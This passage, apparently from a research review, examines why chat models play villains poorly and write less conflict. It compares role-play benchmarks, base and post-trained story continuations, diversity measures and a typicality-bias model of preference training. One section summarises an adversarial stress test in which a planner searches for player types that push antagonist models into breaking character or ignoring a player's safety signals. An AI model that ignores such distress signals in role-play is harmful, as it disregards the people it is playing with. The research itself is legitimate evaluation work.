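| GLM-4.6 | 3.41 | 3.34 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 0.45 |
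| Kimi K2 | 3.10 | 3.05 | 2.66 | 2.79 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 3.27 | 2.97 | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 3.37 | 2.89 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Grok-4-fast | 3.25 | 3.09 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 2.63 | 2.48 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.26 | 3.09 | 2.63 | 2.41 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-max | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Average of all 18 | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 0.59 |

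The average falls at every step. It falls by 0.43 from flawed-but-good characters to egoists, and every entry did worse with egoists. It falls by only 0.09 from egoists to villains, and four entries (GLM-4.6, Kimi K2, Qwen3-max and OpenAI's o3) did at least as well with villains as with egoists.

The models seem to have trouble as soon as a character stops meaning well, which is hard to explain as avoidance of harmful content. An egoist who flatters his boss to get a promotion breaks no safety rule, while a villain who tortures prisoners comes much closer to breaking one. Training could still be the cause, since chat models are trained to be considerate, but the trouble would then come more from a general habit than from forbidden topics.

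Two changes to the set-up made almost no difference to villain scores. Villains averaged 2.61 when models were told "you are" the character and 2.60 when they were told they were playing the character. For the seven models with an optional reasoning mode, villains scored 2.59 with reasoning off and 2.57 with it on. Reasoning evidently does not help a model plan a better deception, at least in a scene of this length.

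Yi and colleagues describe a typical failure in which the model replaces scheming with open aggression, which they illustrate with one scene, Claude's version of Maeve. Their figures for individual traits offer some support. Among villains, the average penalty was 3.55 for "hypocritical" characters and 3.54 for "deceitful" ones, against 3.33 for "cruel" ones. One of the least penalised villains was Francis Begbie, the pub brawler in *Trainspotting*, a role that requires little subtlety. However, traits are a poor guide to individual characters. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* share four of their five traits (malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative), yet Kate's penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89.

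### Whether safety training is the cause

Yi and colleagues attribute the weak villains to safety training, which rewards honesty and consideration and might therefore suppress deceit and selfishness even in fiction. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. They compared finished chat models with each other, without including a base model or the same model before and after safety training, so the gap could have existed before that training.

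The paper offers the trait penalties as indirect evidence that safety training makes models worse at playing villains. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. But "loyal" was one of the hardest common traits to portray. Loyal moral paragons had an average penalty of 3.43, higher than the 3.33 for cruel villains, and the 23 loyal villains had a penalty of 3.74. Safety training seems unlikely to stop a model from portraying loyalty. Loyalty may be hard to portray because it depends on a particular relationship, and deceit may be hard for the same reason, since it needs a particular person to deceive.

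The other indirect evidence is the villain ranking. Anthropic's four Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety training, ranked 10th, 12th, 14th and 16th. However, Grok-4-fast ranked 15th, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-max ranked below all four Claude models, though none of these three is known for being especially cautious.

Still, the results give some support to the claim about Claude. The four Claude entries' scores fell by an average of 0.72 from paragons to villains, compared with 0.56 for the other 14. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the largest fall of any entry from egoists to villains, at 0.33. Rankings are much less informative, because 10th and 16th place were only 0.08 apart. Turning off reasoning raised Qwen3-max's villain score by 0.15, enough to lift it from last place to level with Claude Opus 4.1.

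Yi and colleagues also point out that villain scores do not follow the Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes for the better of two chat answers. GLM-4.6 ranked first for villains but tenth on the Arena. This is evidence about villains only if hero scores follow the Arena more closely, and they may not, since Qwen3-max, also tenth on the Arena, had the lowest score for moral paragons.

### The missing human ratings

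Yi and colleagues do not report any human ratings of the performances to check the judge's scores against, and they do not say which model did the judging. The July 2026 conference version of the paper adds a limitations section that covers genre, language and prompts but not the judge.

A chat model that plays villains badly might also judge them badly. It might favor crude villains, or mark a clever lie as a flaw because it failed to identify the lie's purpose. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* reports that reward models, which developers train to score answers, often do little better than chance at judging role-play. A general chat model that checks for a list of flaws may do better, but this would need to be tested.

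Villains may also be harder to play than heroes. Heroes can usually say what they mean, but a schemer has to say one thing while wanting another, and the model has to keep track of what his victim knows. Yi and colleagues could have tested this by having the judge score the novelists' own dialogue. If it also marked down Maeve's original lines, the gap would reflect the roles or the judge more than the models.

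### A replication with rewritten characters

A later paper, *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026), fills some of these gaps by comparing 211 characters whose profiles all followed the same format. About half came from films, television dramas and animation, and language models generated the rest. GPT-4o rated each profile's morality from 1 to 10. The researchers classed characters rated 5 or less as immoral, which split the set almost evenly.

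Five open-weight models then played these characters, and GPT-4o judged the results. In scenes with three characters, mostly immoral casts scored 17% to 24% lower than mostly moral ones, and the gap was statistically significant for every model. It made little difference whether the model already knew the character or whether the profile was a list or prose. A human evaluation, which Moral RolePlay lacks, showed the same trend.

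(Immoral characters also scored lower in one-to-one interviews, but one of the five parts of the interview score is "toxicity control". A model might lose marks there for playing a nasty character accurately.)

Jun and colleagues also rewrote good characters as bad and bad characters as good, keeping details such as name and background the same. For the larger Qwen3 model, turning good characters bad lowered the scene score by 22.2 points, while turning bad characters good raised it by only 3.5. The drop and the rise should have been about equal if only morality had changed.

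One possible reason is that rewriting damages any profile, for example by leaving a character with a past that no longer fits. Suppose the damage d is the same in both directions and the effect of morality is m. Then

m + d = 22.2 and m − d = 3.5

which gives m ≈ 12.8 and d ≈ 9.4. The same sum for DeepSeek-V3.2, the other model in this experiment, gives m ≈ 10.8. This is a rough calculation and the assumption behind it could be wrong, but it suggests that immorality really does make a character harder for these models, and that the figure of 22 overstates by how much.

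Jun and colleagues also compared Olmo 3 at two stages of its training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model scored 15.9 on character fidelity for moral casts and 13.4 for immoral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. After preference training with DPO, the score for moral casts was little changed at 16.7, but the score for immoral casts had fallen by almost half, to 7.0.

This is much better evidence for the training explanation than anything in Moral RolePlay, but it comes from a single model whose earlier version was already a kind of chat model. Jun and colleagues caution that training may not explain the whole gap, because immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be hard to write regardless of training.

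They also found a way to recover some of the lost fidelity without further training. At every token, a program runs the model twice, once with the full profile and once with a cleaned-up profile that leaves out the immoral traits. Each run gives every possible next token a score z, and the program combines them:

z = z(full) + [z(full) − z(clean)]

The bracketed part is what the immoral traits contributed, so adding it counts that contribution twice. Fidelity for immoral casts rose from 6.4 to 14.4 with the small Qwen3 model and from 15.8 to 24.4 with Mistral Small. Overall scores for moral casts rose slightly with Qwen3 and fell slightly with Mistral Small. A safety classifier flagged less than 0.7% of the villains' lines.

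If the models had not learned how such people behave, there would have been nothing useful in the brackets to amplify. The result also makes it less likely, at least in this experiment, that the judge simply preferred nice characters, because such a judge should have given the nastier performances lower marks.

### Choosing as the character would choose

Playing a villain also means making the decisions a villain would make. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose what their character values or what their training favours. The characters are ordinary people, so the paper tests selfish or unscrupulous choices more than villainy.

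The dataset began with 8,000 one-line character descriptions, such as a trade compliance officer who advises on export rules. GPT-4o expanded each into a full profile and wrote a situation involving a moral conflict. It then wrote a set of values that most people would endorse in that situation, and an opposing value for the character to hold. It used these to write two-option dilemmas at three levels of difficulty. After volunteers screened the dilemmas, 23,871 remained.

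Seventeen models chose an option and explained why. On average they sided with the character's value about 37% of the time.

| Model | Sided with the character's value |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% |
| Kimi K2 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51% |
| GLM-4.6 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% |

Making the dilemma harder had little effect. A language model sorted the answers, and here the researchers checked it by having three volunteers sort 1,000 answers. The volunteers' proportions nearly matched the model's. This supports the totals, but disagreements over individual answers could have cancelled out.

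The weak point is the value assigned to each character. One published example is a community leader who brings her neighbourhood together and often reports local problems. GPT-4o gave her the value of putting individual autonomy and personal gain above the community. When an influential resident threatened to withdraw his support unless she put his demands first, Qwen2.5-7B refused him. Lai and colleagues counted this as a failure to follow the role, but most readers of the description would say that she had acted in character. If many items are like this one, the low percentages partly reflect models resolving contradictory instructions in the more natural way.

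Still, the brief can't explain the spread from 13% to 59%, because every model had the same one. The order of the models also differs from the villain ranking. DeepSeek-V3 took the character's side in half the dilemmas but had the second-lowest villain score in Moral RolePlay, so a model that is willing to make bad choices can apparently still be poor at playing a bad person.

The preference was fairly easy to change. Lai and colleagues trained two small models on answers that followed the role. Both then sided with the character more often in all eight role categories, and their results on tests of general ability changed only slightly. Asking the models to reason step by step had much less effect on the preference.

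### Villains who are all alike

Chat models told to be wicked were too extreme in an experiment by Wubuli and colleagues, published in the journal *Ethics & Behavior* in 2026. If reluctance were the whole problem, they should have been too mild. *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, an article in the newsletter Beautiful Minds by a psychologist who helped devise one of the questionnaires, describes the experiment.

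The researchers gave moral dilemmas to 404 people in China and measured their personalities. They also collected 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek playing assigned personalities. Four of the traits were dark: Machiavellianism (cold manipulation), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. The dilemmas came from a method that separates three influences on a person's choices: the consequences, the moral rules involved and a general preference for doing nothing.

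People with darker traits paid less attention to moral rules, and so did the models when they played dark characters. But the models' attention to rules dropped almost to zero, unlike real people's. The models also gave practically the same answers for all four dark traits, even though the researchers had explained to them how the traits differ. In people, the traits differ noticeably, and only Machiavellianism and sadism went with less attention to rules. The models' good characters were just as hard to tell apart, so the sameness isn't limited to villains.

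Answering dilemmas is very different from writing dialogue, but the result resembles what happened to Maeve. The models turned both a narcissist and a manipulator into a generic bad person, the kind who shouts. On this evidence, the models' villains are at least as crude as they are tame, and a model's villains could stay crude even if its developers removed all its caution.

An earlier experiment had more favourable results for the models. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When AI "possesses" personality*, collected 4,832 responses from GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0 and found that both could simulate good and evil personalities at different strengths. The two findings are compatible, since a model may be able to vary how good or evil a personality is without being able to distinguish one kind of evil from another.

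The Claude family also doesn't seem unusually resistant to taking on another character's morals. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* gave models a questionnaire about moral values while they played various characters. It found that Claude models were the most consistent when they answered repeatedly as the same character. A model's family had only a mild effect on how much its answers changed from one character to another, and within a family, larger models' answers changed more.

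### An antagonist with a player in the room

In a game, the villain faces a person who can argue, plead or stop playing. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemma 4, one of the few newer models in this line of research. Each played the antagonist in a game under four rules: stay menacing, stay in character, respect the player's safety signals, and keep the intensity right for the genre.

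A language model played the user. A planning program kept devising new kinds of player who might get the tested model to break a rule, and it returned to the kinds that had worked. Each tested model had 240 conversations of up to eight turns. GPT-5-mini judged the replies and agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (77%).

Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of its conversations. The two open-weight models mostly made the opposite mistake and carried on after the player had signalled discomfort. Qwen3-32B did this in 58% of conversations and Gemma 4 in 62%. These rates come from a search for failures, so ordinary players would see fewer of them.

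Ghate and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety training makes it less willing to play the role. But Claude's lapses were concentrated in conversations where the player tried to pause the scene or step outside the game, which makes this explanation less clear-cut. A human game master would probably stop speaking in character at that point too, and a rule to stay in character can conflict with a rule to respect safety signals.

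Yi and colleagues' account suggests that chat models would soften their villains under pressure from a distressed player, but the other two models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, often failed to soften them when they should have. However, keeping up a threat for eight turns is easier than other parts of playing a villain, such as deception, which the rules of this game did not require.

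## What base models write and what each stage of post-training changes

To find out whether post-training made a chat model's stories less dark, researchers have to compare it with the base model it came from. They also need human-written stories for comparison, because a base model may write dark stories only because people do.

### How dark human fiction is

Computational literary scholars seem to have measured mood far more often than counted villains. The closest figure for how common villains are in novels is still 2.6%, the share of portrayals that Gemini labelled as villains for Moral RolePlay.

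In *Graphing Jane Austen*, Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2012) had 519 scholars and students of Victorian literature assign characters from British novels to roles such as protagonist and antagonist. The readers rated only 435 of the roughly 2,000 characters listed, according to the book on the same project, and presumably picked the ones they remembered. The proportion of antagonists among them would be a poor guide to fiction in general.

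In *Hierarchy in the Library*, an earlier paper from the same group, Johnson, Carroll and colleagues (2008) found that antagonists in Victorian novels want almost nothing except social dominance, while protagonists are cooperative and friendly. This fits the sign-flipping part of Nardo's argument, but it doesn't change how common antagonists are.

The pairing rate is probably much higher than the villain share. *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3* (2022) cites the folklorist Vladimir Propp for the view that a good story needs a hero, a villain and a victim. Propp studied Russian fairy tales, and many modern stories have no villain. Even if every novel had one, villains would be a small minority of the characters.

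Unhappy endings are also hard to count. Nearly a quarter of the films that Tian and colleagues used followed one of two unhappy arcs. *Analyzing Features for the Detection of Happy Endings in German Novels* (Jannidis, Reger and colleagues, 2016) labelled the endings of 212 novels, mostly from the nineteenth century, and half were happy. That even split looks deliberate, since it makes a classifier easier to test, so it isn't safe to use as a base rate.

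Their experiment is more useful as a warning about judging plots by mood. A program that used emotional words to guess which novels ended happily scored 73%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A simpler version mostly did worse than chance on novels published after 1848. The program missed the happy ending of Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, which is only about 250 words long, however the researchers divided the book.

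The mood figures weakly suggest that human fiction is mixed in mood and tends to end positively. *Letting Emotions Flow* (2018) found that positive words were about one and a half times as common as negative words in the last part of a book, and interpreted this as a sign that authors prefer happy endings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because English prose generally contains more positive words than negative ones. *Computational analyses of the topics, sentiments, literariness, creativity and beauty of texts* (2022) scored the main topics of six kinds of English literature for happiness and fear. Short stories scored slightly higher than novels on happiness (0.52 against 0.45) and much lower on fear (0.73 against 1.06). Most experiments on chat models use short stories, so their human baselines may be milder than baselines drawn from novels would be.

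In human fiction, villains are a small share of characters, and perhaps a quarter of plots go badly for the hero. On this rough scale, a base model's prior towards dark material counts as strong if its stories are clearly darker than human ones, and weak if they are clearly milder.

### Four versions of one model

The most detailed comparison is *Narrative Flattening*, in which Li and colleagues cut human stories short and had four versions of the larger Olmo 3 model (32 billion parameters) finish them. The versions were the base model and the copies saved after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

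The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me a Story, whose authors wrote to prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Each version wrote about 67,000 continuations, five from every cut, and the researchers compared them with the rest of the original human-written story.

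A classifier then assigned each sentence one of 28 emotions, which the researchers combined into groups. "Conflict" means anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust. "Surprise and curiosity" also includes confusion and realisation. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each group for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Emotion | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
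| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors did, and the final chat model wrote well under half as much as the human authors did. Neutral sentences rose from 13% in the base model to 45% in the chat model.

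One example in the paper is a workshop story about a painter. The text is cut off just after he wakes from an episode in which a painted room seemed to cross into ordinary life. In the human version, he smells bacon and realises that Paul must be making breakfast. The base model has him wake in dread, sure that something is terribly wrong. In the final chat model's version, he sits up with creaking joints and feels strangely refreshed.

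In the lower rows of the table, the final version wrote slightly more fear and sadness than the human writers and slightly less warmth. It mainly lacked anger and contempt, which people usually direct at somebody. A story about a lonely widower can be very sad, but a story needs at least two people at odds to have much conflict. This pattern fits a shortage of antagonists better than a general bias toward cheerful stories.

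In another of the paper's examples, a chat model writes menace without conflict. A human author interrupts a blissful snorkelling trip with the lunch bell. In the chat model's continuation of the same trip, a sinuous shadow moves along the sand and the swimmer freezes, but then the silt stirs and the shadow dissolves.

### Whether post-training overshoots

Li and colleagues say that post-training overshoots the human level of conflict, surprise and neutral tone, so that each ends up further from it than it was in the base model. Their figures for *The New Yorker* support this only for neutral tone, and by a small margin.

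| Measure | Base model minus human | Final model minus human |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | +26.7 | −12.3 |
| Surprise and curiosity | +11.5 | −8.0 |
| Neutral | −15.5 | +16.4 |

The base model wrote 2.3 times as much conflict as the human authors, who wrote 2.6 times as much as the final model. By ratio, the final model is therefore slightly farther from the human authors than the base model was, but in percentage points it is less than half as far.

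For conflict, the claim also holds in the two amateur collections, because the base model started out at about the human level there.

| Share of sentences showing conflict | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Tell Me a Story | 11.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| StoryStar | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

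These amateur figures are probably the better evidence that post-training suppresses conflict, although they show a much smaller drop. The base model wrote about as much conflict as people did, and the final model wrote about half as much. This comparison doesn't depend on the 47% figure, and there are several reasons to doubt that figure.

The chat model also adjusted much less to the story it was continuing. The human totals for conflict, surprise and curiosity combined ranged from 23% on StoryStar to 41% in *The New Yorker*, while the chat model's ranged only from 17% to 21%.

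### Which stage does it

On the *New Yorker* stories, 92% of the fall in conflict occurred during SFT. On StoryStar, where the fall was much smaller, less than a third of it occurred during SFT and more than half during DPO. RLVR never lowered conflict by more than 0.7 points.

The step from the base model to SFT is the hardest to interpret because the researchers also changed the prompt there. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the other three versions were told to act as a fiction writer and finish the story in about as many words as the original. An instruction to finish leads a model to start resolving the plot, but the base model had no indication that a story cut at 90% was nearly over.

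Li and colleagues tested this by adding the instructions to the base model's prompt as ordinary text. On the *New Yorker* stories, conflict and surprise together fell from 79% to 69%, compared with 37% after SFT, so the instructions account for about a quarter of the drop. On the amateur stories, they made hardly any difference. This leaves training to account for most of the effect, though the control is imperfect because a base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions and may treat them as part of the document.

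The effects of the later steps are easier to interpret because the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR all had the same prompt. DPO lowered conflict by a fifth to a third in each collection, and it halved surprise and curiosity in the *New Yorker* continuations. DPO also caused the decline in Jun and colleagues' role-play test, where the version after SFT still played immoral characters about as well as moral ones. The two measures can differ on SFT because a model may write fewer quarrels by default and still be able to play a bully when asked.

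The results also depended on where the researchers cut the story. When they cut *New Yorker* stories at 40%, the SFT version's continuations had about as much conflict and surprise (42.5%) as the human ones (42.0%). When they cut at 90%, the SFT version's figure fell to 29.2%, while the human figure was still 39.5%. So after SFT alone, the model could sustain a human level of tension over a long stretch, but it wrote calmer final pages than human authors do. After RLVR, the figure was around 20% wherever they cut the story.

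### Reasons to doubt the 47%

When Olmo's base model continued *New Yorker* stories, its sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 in the human endings and 15 in the final model's. Each sentence gets a single label, so a rambling sentence with one burst of anger may count as conflict where a human author would have written one angry sentence and three calm ones.

Sentence length can't be the whole explanation, because the base model's sentences were also two and a half times as long as the human ones in Tell Me a Story, and its conflict there was close to normal. But other results also suggest that the base model doesn't favor dark material in general. It wrote only a quarter as much fear and sadness as the human-written *New Yorker* stories contain, while a model that tends to write dark material should have written more. Nearly four-fifths of its sentences were instead labeled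 as either conflict or surprise and curiosity, and the latter group includes confusion, a likely label for text that makes little sense.

The researchers also sampled at a high temperature, 1.2. Chat models can stay coherent at this setting, but a base model spreads its probability more widely and is more likely to drift away from the story. When the researchers added the instructions to the base model's prompt, the stylistic variety of its continuations of *New Yorker* openings fell from three times the human level to below it. This suggests that many of the continuations written without instructions were no longer stories of that kind.

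Sampling settings can decide the outcome of this sort of comparison. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the style of model and human texts. On one set of measures, GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at 0. A base model, Llama 3.1, matched human writing best overall. These results are another reason to suspect that Olmo's base model would have looked less extreme under gentler settings.

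The classifier is a smaller worry. On 1,000 test sentences, it chose the right group 66% of the time and found about half of the conflict sentences. Li and colleagues calculate that errors at this rate would shrink a real gap by about half and could not create one. Their calculation is reasonable for ordinary prose, but it assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on every kind of text. The classifier was trained on literary sentences, and it may misclassify a 41-word run-on sentence from a base model sampled at too high a temperature in ways that a test on literary sentences would not reveal.

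### Three other families

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). They report conflict, surprise and curiosity as a single total. In the table, each arrow runs from the base model's figure to the chat model's, and the human figure for the same stories is in brackets. The human figure for *The New Yorker* varies because they matched each model family to a different subset of stories.

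| Family | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 79 → 21 (41) | 45 → 20 (27) | 33 → 17 (23) |
| Qwen2.5 | 68 → 39 (41) | 44 → 29 (25) | 30 → 29 (23) |
| Llama 3.1 | 68 → 35 (37) | 58 → 56 (25) | 57 → 56 (23) |
| Gemma 3 | 55 → 33 (33) | 48 → 28 (25) | 47 → 25 (23) |

The total fell in all nine of the new comparisons, so the drop isn't unique to Olmo, but the size of the drop varied. On *New Yorker* stories, the three chat models' totals were within about two points of the human authors' total, and on the amateur stories they were above it. Llama's total hardly changed on the amateur stories, where its chat model still wrote more than twice the human amount.

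Only Olmo's chat model ended up far below the human level. For the other three families, post-training looks more like a correction than a suppression, at least on this measure. But the measure is a total, so a chat model that replaced every quarrel with a moment of wonder would keep the same score. These three may therefore still write less conflict than people do.

All three are fairly small models from 2024 and early 2025. The base models behind the leading commercial systems are not public, so outside researchers cannot run the same test on the models most people use for fiction.

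### What the experiment leaves out

The score measures conflict, which can come from a couple arguing about the washing-up as well as from a villain. More conflict probably does mean more antagonists on average, but the villains this measure is most likely to miss are hidden ones, the kind Nardo's argument depends on.

The cut also comes late, 40% of the way through each story. By then the author has usually set the tone and introduced the main characters, including the villain if there is one. The models were therefore continuing conflicts that someone else had set up, and the experiment can't measure how often they would have started their own. Li and colleagues expect larger effects when a model writes freely, so they treat their estimates as a lower bound.

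This seems right for the chat models, given how rarely GPT-4 wrote an unhappy plot without being asked. It is harder to say what a base model would do. Without an opening, nothing directs it to write a story, and any opening a researcher supplies will make some kinds of plot more likely than others. A base model may have no natural rate of villainy apart from the text it is given to continue. Olmo's base model wrote 47% conflict after one sort of opening and 10% after another.

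### Fewer kinds of story

Post-training also makes a model's stories more alike, which could make villains rarer even if the training didn't target them. Karouzos and colleagues measured this loss of variety in the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters. Each version of the model wrote 16 stories for each of 500 writing prompts from a Reddit forum.

The measure, called the Vendi score, estimates how many different kinds of story there are among the 16. A separate model turns each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program works out how similar every pair of stories is. It puts the similarities in a 16-by-16 table, divides them by 16 and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ₁₆. These add up to 1 and show how far the stories spread out in separate directions. The score is

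V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all 16 stories have the same meaning, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0 and the score is 1. If they fall into four equal groups, with stories identical within each group and completely unrelated across groups, four eigenvalues are ¼ and the score is 4. Sixteen completely unrelated stories would score 16.

| Version of Olmo 3 (7B) | Effective kinds of story among 16 |
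|---|---|
| Base model | 6.9 |
| Answers directly: after SFT, DPO, RLVR | 3.2, 2.8, 2.6 |
| Reasons first: after SFT, DPO, RLVR | 2.9, 2.6, 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only (six models) | 6.7 to 7.0 |

SFT caused most of the loss, accounting for 86% in the line of models that answers directly and 93% in the line that reasons first. Averaged over all 15 tasks, however, preference training also caused a large share of the loss in the direct line. Making the final reasoning model skip its reasoning raised the score only from 2.6 to 2.8, so the narrowing comes mainly from what the model learned in training rather than from reasoning before it writes.

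The last row, which is the most informative, covers Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or preference training. These models kept practically all of the base model's variety. The rewards were mainly for tasks like mathematics and code, so they put little pressure on how the models wrote fiction. Together with RLVR's small effect on conflict, this result makes reinforcement learning with checkable rewards an unlikely cause of the shortage of villains.

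Variety is only useful if the stories are also good. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini preferred both final chat models' stories to the base model's 97.3% of the time. The models trained with reinforcement learning alone beat the base model in only 49% to 55% of pairs. GPT-4.1 mini is itself a chat model and may have favoured prose like its own, but such a large margin is hard to explain by that bias alone.

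Part of the base model's variety was probably just bad writing. On a scale from 0 to 1 for variety of wording, its stories scored 0.23, compared with about 0.8 for the chat models' stories. The base model's 16 stories differed widely in meaning, so the repetition was presumably inside each story, with the same phrases coming round again and again. Base models are prone to this at low temperatures, and Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6. (Li and colleagues used twice that, so neither experiment shows the base model at its best.)

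On tasks with right answers, Karouzos and colleagues could distinguish a real loss of variety from a reduction in errors. When they counted only correct solutions, between 57% and 64% of the drop in variety remained in mathematics, compared with less than 10% on one of the programming tests. Nobody can do the same calculation for stories, which have no right answers. The real loss of variety in fiction is probably smaller than the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 suggests, but it would be surprising if there were none.

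A different measure supports this. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) gave a base model ten answers to the same prompt in a row and measured how hard the last one still was to predict after the others. It multiplied the result by a second number, which is low when the individual answers are implausible, so that gibberish would not count as variety. The score fell at every stage of the older Olmo 2, from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR. The prompts were general and the answers were at most 100 tokens long, so this is evidence about variety, not about fiction. The safeguard against gibberish is also imperfect, since scrambled text scored higher than coherent text (0.29 against 0.19) in one test with made-up answers.

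If a loss of variety removes the rarest plots first, betrayals would become scarcer, but so would shipwrecks and lottery wins. The emotion figures suggest that something else also changed in the larger Olmo model, because conflict fell below the human level while fear and sadness rose slightly above it. A loss of variety alone doesn't obviously explain why anger would fall but sadness wouldn't.

### Whether the pull was ever strong

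Olmo's results are evidence against a strong general pull towards conflict in base models, which should have added conflict to every sort of story. Olmo's base model wrote more conflict than the human authors only with *New Yorker* openings, where its text was at its strangest. On the amateur stories, it wrote about as much as they did. The base models in the other three families exceeded the human total in all nine comparisons, but that excess could be surprise and curiosity rather than conflict, since Olmo's base model overproduced both in every collection, even where its conflict was normal.

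None of these base models was clearly milder than human authors, and Olmo's post-training removed about half of the conflict from the amateur stories. These results also count against the opposite view, that base models wrote little dark fiction to begin with.

Base models probably write about as much open conflict as the fiction they learned from. This is evidence against the version of the rival explanation in which chat models write mild stories because base models did. It is weaker evidence against the version that matters for Nardo, in which models assign a low probability to a good character turning bad, because neither the emotion scores nor the variety scores measure how often that happens.

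## Which training signals remove conflict and villains

Conflict declines during SFT and preference training, but both stages mix thousands of kinds of example, including recipes, computer code, fiction and requests that the model should refuse, and it is unclear which of these, if any, remove villains. The four main explanations are safety training that penalises deceit and cruelty, human raters who prefer familiar text, a small set of example stories with outsized influence, and the models' weak grasp of plot. All four could be partly right, and no experiment has separated them. Still, the studies that changed the training suggest that the choice of stories and judges matters more than the training method.

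### Safety training

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests and to be honest and considerate. Developers include example refusals in SFT and, in preference training, pairs of answers in which the safer one is marked as better. A model could learn from these examples only that it shouldn't help with real poisonings, or it could learn that cruel and deceitful words are bad in any context, including a villain's lines. The second lesson would make its villains rarer and milder.

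If safety training explains the lack of villains and dark plot turns, the loss should be limited to dark material, since safety training does not encourage a model to reuse the same names and settings. The loss should also be worst where a villain comes closest to causing real harm, and a model without safety training should write villains well.

Writers suspected a conflict between safety and fiction before ChatGPT existed. For *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), professional writers tried a tool built on LaMDA, which Google had trained on conversations that people had labelled as safe and sensible. One writer described good writing as "transgressive". In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), some models refused dark requests, and a writer complained that "every story ends with a moralizing conclusion". These are impressions from a few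 people, and they can't separate the effects of safety training from those of other training aims. In LaMDA's case, training for either safe or sensible answers could make a story dull.

The best evidence for this explanation is still the role-play test in which Olmo 3 became much worse at playing immoral characters after DPO. Jun and colleagues conclude that training after SFT suppresses the tokens a model needs to portray immorality. But an answer in the DPO data can be preferred because it is clearer, fuller or more polite, so the test links the decline to a stage of training but doesn't show that the safety examples in that stage caused it.

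*Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) found that models helping with creative writing moralised less on sensitive topics than on harmless ones. This fits badly with the simplest safety explanation, because if safety training directly caused the moralising, sensitive topics should have provoked more of it. The paper suggests that models respond cautiously and briefly to controversial themes, which would leave less room for a moral.

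### A taste for familiar text

Preference training could also remove villains even if no rater disapproves of them. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters tend to favour text that feels familiar, and that preference training turns this mild "typicality bias" into a strong one. The bias has some support from psychology experiments, in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and tended to believe statements that were easy to read.

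*Verbalized Sampling* uses a base model's probabilities as a measure of how typical a text is. Leaving out a noise term, the reward for an answer y is

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

where u(y) is the answer's true quality, p(y) is the probability the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the bias. RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty β for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The solution to that problem is well known. Each answer's new probability q(y) is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

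q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

γ is 1 without any bias and rises above 1 with one, which makes the probable answers more probable and the rare ones rarer among equally good answers. Because α is divided by β, which is usually small, a slight bias can have a large effect. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3.

Suppose a story has just two possible endings, equally good, and the base model gives the happy one a probability of 76% and the unhappy one 24%. With γ at 3, the unhappy ending's share falls to

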